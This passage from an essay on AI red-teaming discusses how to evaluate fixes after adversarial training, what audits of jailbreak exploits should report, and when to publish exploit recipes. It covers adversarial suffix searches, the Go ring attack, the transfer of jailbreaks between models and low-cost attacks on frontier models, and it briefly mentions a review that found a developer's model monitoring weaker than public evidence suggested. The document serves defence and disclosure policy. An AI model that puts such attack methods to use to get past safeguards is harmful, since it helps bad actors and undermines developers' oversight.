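How well a repair seems to work depends on which attacks the developers try afterwards. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested it in several ways:

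- It resisted all the attacks from the human contest, apart from one that the automatic scoring had wrongly counted as a success.
- GPT-Red, allowed to write new attacks on the copied contest scenarios, succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- On the strongest attacks and whole types of scenario kept out of training, the model's success rate at resisting ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

Scoring errors kept every model below 100%. Even so, a report that gave only the first result would make the repair look nearly perfect, although the last result shows that many difficult attacks still worked. The results also show that training on attacks can help against unfamiliar ones, so a repair need not be as narrow as the one Kutasov and colleagues warn about.

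GPT-Red had finished training before the company used it to train GPT-5.6. A stricter test would train a new attacker against the repaired model. Tseng and colleagues did this with KataGo and found that its defences, which had held against the original attack, still left it open to others.

### What to report for each exploit

Existing measures cover some of what an auditor needs. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how quickly a program finds failures, how many types it covers and how severe they are. It also measures how many are false alarms, how often a failure happens again and how different it is from known attacks. None of these six measures covers whether a person could understand the failure or cause it. For each exploit, an audit report should state:

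1. How the auditors found it. This includes whether a person or a machine did the search, what access the attacker had, how many attempts it made and how the auditors scored success. Scoring alone can change the result several times over. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges, and the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

2. The results of the prediction, execution and cause tests. Each result needs the number of people or cases and the success rate without the recipe. If nobody ran a test, the report should say so, because readers may otherwise take a convincing description for a tested one.

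3. The skill and cost needed. The cost of discovering an exploit should be separate from the cost of using it. An attack may take months of computing to find and an afternoon to learn, or it may need the machine every time.

4. Transfer, with the system where the auditors found the exploit and every system where they tried it. The direction matters. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The report should also say how often the exploit works again on the original system, since some of the contest's successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them.

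5. Success after the fix. The report should give separate rates for the original exploit, for new attacks from the same attacker, and for a fresh attacker that has trained or searched against the repaired system. It should also state how much time and computing the fresh attacker had, because a failed attack after an hour is much weaker evidence than a failed attack after a month.

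## When should a readable exploit be published?

Researchers can usually publish a readable exploit if the failure does little harm, as in Go, or once developers have had time to build a defence. But if a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, the people who find it have good reason to share the exploit itself only with the affected companies, and to publish just the kind of weakness it uses, how often it works and on which systems.

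### How a recipe changes the risk

Once an exploit is written as instructions people can follow, they can use it without the computing power needed to find it. Wang and colleagues spent 2,223 GPU-days training the adversary that found the ring attack, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Pelrine then carried out the attack without computer help, and other players could learn it from a video. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and use it against a closed one.

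A fixed string is easier to contain than a recipe. A company can block the string by looking for an exact match, and small changes often break it, as when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their suffixes. The block won't stop anyone who can run a new search, but it will stop people who only copied the string. With a recipe, those people could reword the attack until the filter no longer recognised it.

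Both kinds of exploit can work on other companies' systems. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks found on small open models that then worked on the most advanced ones. But companies' defences differ a great deal. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation where several of the Go researchers have worked, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

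A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still be dangerous to publish because it could work on a competitor's. But if an attacker can break a model for $300, keeping one jailbreak secret protects the model only from people who lack the skill or patience to find another.

Defenders also gain more from a recipe than from a string. Developers can use the recipe to write new test cases and check whether a fix covers them. Users can learn when to distrust a system. For example, someone who analyses games with KataGo can double-check its evaluation whenever a large ring of stones appears. Outside critics can test a company's claim to have fixed a weakness, even if they can't afford to run the original search.

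Some findings mainly help either defenders or attackers. Ben-Tov and colleagues discovered that suffixes dominate a model's attention, which let them build a defence, but nobody learned to write a suffix by hand. Pelrine's double threat against the retrained KataGo may mainly help attackers. It won him a game, but it may not be what the machine was doing, so developers who trained only against his version could miss the weakness the machine had found.

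A description can also help an attacker less than expected. Pelrine knew how the gift attack worked and still couldn't use it against KataGo at 256 visits. The teams that rebuilt published jailbreaks needed templates and settings as well as a category name. Before publishing, researchers could therefore run the execution test under secure conditions, giving the draft description to some people and not to others. If the description makes no difference, publishing it probably adds little risk, but a small test can't establish that. If ten people try and all fail, the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as 31%, and a determined attacker may be more skilled than any of them.

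### What three groups chose to publish

The Go researchers published almost everything, and the worst likely result was a lost game of Go. They gave game records to David Wu for KataGo's training, put their code and many games online, and let the public play against the adversary for a month.

In return, they got quick independent checks. Wu confirmed both the passing trick and the ring attack, and online players found new kinds of ring to add to KataGo's training.

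That training worked until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary then beat the retrained network again, winning 7 of 40 games even at 100,000 visits. The retraining still forced the attackers to use about 50% more computing power.

The researchers who introduced GCG, the best-known search for gibberish suffixes, notified companies before publishing it in 2023. Advance notice gives a company time to block particular strings, but it can't remove the weakness that lets a search find more. Other researchers, including Ben-Tov and colleagues, have kept using the method, and some of their work led to defences. It is unclear how much harm attackers did with it.

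GCG also showed how awkward it is to report a weakness that many companies share. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites GCG as an example of a flaw that can affect many AI systems at once. Companies that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so whoever finds such a flaw has to contact each company separately.

MLCommons publishes its taxonomy of jailbreaks but withholds the attacks in its benchmark. Maple and colleagues explain that attackers could use the prompts, and that developers could train their models on them, which would raise the models' scores without making them more robust. The team has published its scoring rules and the error rates of its automated judge, but reserves the prompts, code and individual results for authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

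Maple and colleagues assumed they could never take back anything they published, so they judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They considered how severe and widespread the harm might be, whether it would be reversible, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or something else, such as materials.

For weapons that kill indiscriminately, MLCommons doesn't expect ever to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for individual models once it can give reliable margins of error, because child safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such exploitation. The results would show which models are weak but not how to attack them.

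Because of this secrecy, readers of the benchmark can't tell, for example, why encoded requests did poorly as attacks. The benchmark is also too new for anyone to know whether secrecy will stop developers from training for the test.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for withholding a recipe is strongest when the possible harm is severe, knowledge is the main thing attackers lack, and developers have no good defence. Openly available model weights add to the case, because a company can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so the recipe will keep working on them.

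However, secrecy lasts only until somebody else finds the exploit. If 20 groups search independently and each has a 5% chance of finding it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. For instance, GPT-Red and human contestants independently learned to imitate a model's reasoning. But publication gives the exploit to everyone, while a second discovery may give it to only one more group, who may be researchers themselves.

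Keeping a report private also relies on companies to act on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack using invisible changes to text. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Companies have more reason to reply if they expect the report to be published.

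Withholding evidence can also make a company's safety look better than it is. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The reviewers read an internal version with examples missing from the public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

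Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave the examples out of the public version of the review, but readers of that version had less reason for doubt than the reviewers did. Although the review was about misalignment, not jailbreaks, withholding exploits could mislead readers in the same way. An outsider who sees only a company's summary may trust its defences more than someone who has seen the exploits that got past them.

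Outside review helps only if the reviewers can say what they concluded. Anthropic could veto that review or remove any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing. The terms of a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), protected readers better. METR drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, but METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was removed.

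Similar terms would suit a dangerous exploit, and nobody would need to publish its instructions. A reviewer could try the exploit, report how often it worked before and after a repair, and tell readers if the company had cut something important from the review.

### Where researchers can report an exploit

In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers proposed three improvements to how outsiders report flaws in AI systems: standard reports, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and coordination when one flaw affects many providers.

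*FLARE-AI* describes a reporting tool that is meant to provide the first and third of these. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

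The forms often don't ask for details that developers need to fix an exploit, such as which version of a model failed and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most ask only for the model's name or leave a space for comments. Only two ask whether the flaw is already public, which affects how quickly a company needs to respond.

A person using FLARE-AI fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which companies and public bodies should receive it. The tool doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

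The table shows some of the main channels in their comparison.

| Who runs the channel | Systems covered | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own | Vulnerabilities |
| Google | Its own | Vulnerabilities; harmful content goes to separate channels |
| OpenAI | Its own | Vulnerabilities on one form, safety incidents on another |
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Any | Vulnerabilities |
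| CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents |
| MITRE, an American non-profit organisation | Any | Incidents of all kinds |
| Mozilla's 0din | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents |
| OECD, an organisation of 38 countries | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |

Reporting channels that accept only incidents may be no use for a newly discovered exploit. Incidents have already happened in the real world, and a researcher may find a jailbreak before anyone has misused it.

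Piao and colleagues looked at 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, while 40% paid rewards through a bug bounty. Only about one in five had a safe harbour, a clause that protects researchers who follow the rules from legal action. The share was 67% among the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and 18% among the other 120 with a policy or contact address.

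### Do bug bounties cover jailbreaks?

Piao and colleagues found that only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, while 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it.

The explanation in Google's policy helps explain the difference. A jailbreak, it says, only "impacts a user's own session", whereas a prompt injection lets an outsider harm the user. This is a reasonable way to define a security flaw, but it fits a readable jailbreak badly. If a recipe spreads, thousands of people can use it, and the victims may never have used the model.

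Companies also exclude AI flaws because they are hard to reproduce or have no clear effect on security. Meta, for example, rejects problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Some companies do make exceptions for flaws that are reproducible or demonstrably harmful. A recipe that has passed the execution test would address Meta's objection, but not OpenAI's objection that some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

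Some companies handle jailbreaks outside their ordinary security programmes. Google has a separate channel for abuse, and another bounty policy that Piao and colleagues quote focuses on universal jailbreaks. Of 33 bounties with public prices, 20 paid the same for AI vulnerabilities as for ordinary ones, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

The researchers tracked these policies only until August 2025, so some may have changed since. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws. The company also planned a new round of security testing with outside researchers. A jailbreak can earn such a reward only if the company counts it as a security flaw.

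### Why a software deadline doesn't fit

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell the company privately and agree on a deadline for fixing it, often 90 days. The company writes a patch, its customers install it, and then the researchers publish the details. If the company does nothing, they may publish anyway. The deadline puts pressure on the company, and it works because a programmer can usually find and fix the faulty code.

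A weakness in a model may have no patch, as KataGo's developers found with the ring attack. Google warns that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Publishing at a fixed deadline could therefore give attackers instructions for a working attack while defenders have no new defense.

It's also harder to tell when a repair to a model is finished. A researcher can check a fix to ordinary software by rerunning the exploit and often by inspecting the changed code, but somebody has to attack a repaired model from scratch, which could take longer than the repair itself.

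An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, or put a filter in front of it, without waiting for customers to install anything. This makes a short private warning before publication worthwhile even if a full repair is impossible. The company can't do this for copies of a model that people have downloaded, and its filter doesn't protect other companies' models.

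Under a software deadline, a company's failure to repair a flaw is a reason to publish it, whereas Maple and colleagues consider a flaw more dangerous to publish if nobody can patch it. Both views make sense, because deadlines are meant for flaws that the company could fix if it tried, while Maple and colleagues allow for flaws that pressure won't fix. But a company might claim that a flaw is impossible to fix when it is only expensive to fix, so someone independent needs to check the claim.

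One option is to publish in stages. On the first day, researchers would send the recipe to every affected company they can identify. Soon afterwards they would publish the type of weakness, the attack's success rates and the systems tested, leaving out anything that would let a reader rebuild the attack. They would release the recipe only after a new attacker had tried and mostly failed to break the repaired systems, or once it was circulating so widely that withholding it no longer protected anyone.

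A date would still be useful, but for a review. An independent reviewer who had seen the recipe would then report whether the companies had seriously tried to build a defence. If they hadn't, the reviewer could name them and publish the current success rates, which would put pressure on them without giving attackers the recipe. For a minor failure, such as losing a board game, researchers could publish at once, as the Go team did.

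Companies can also share a defence without sharing the exploit. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that leading developers already use. A company whose model can be broken for under $300 could start with those defences, even if it never learns which recipes its competitors have seen.
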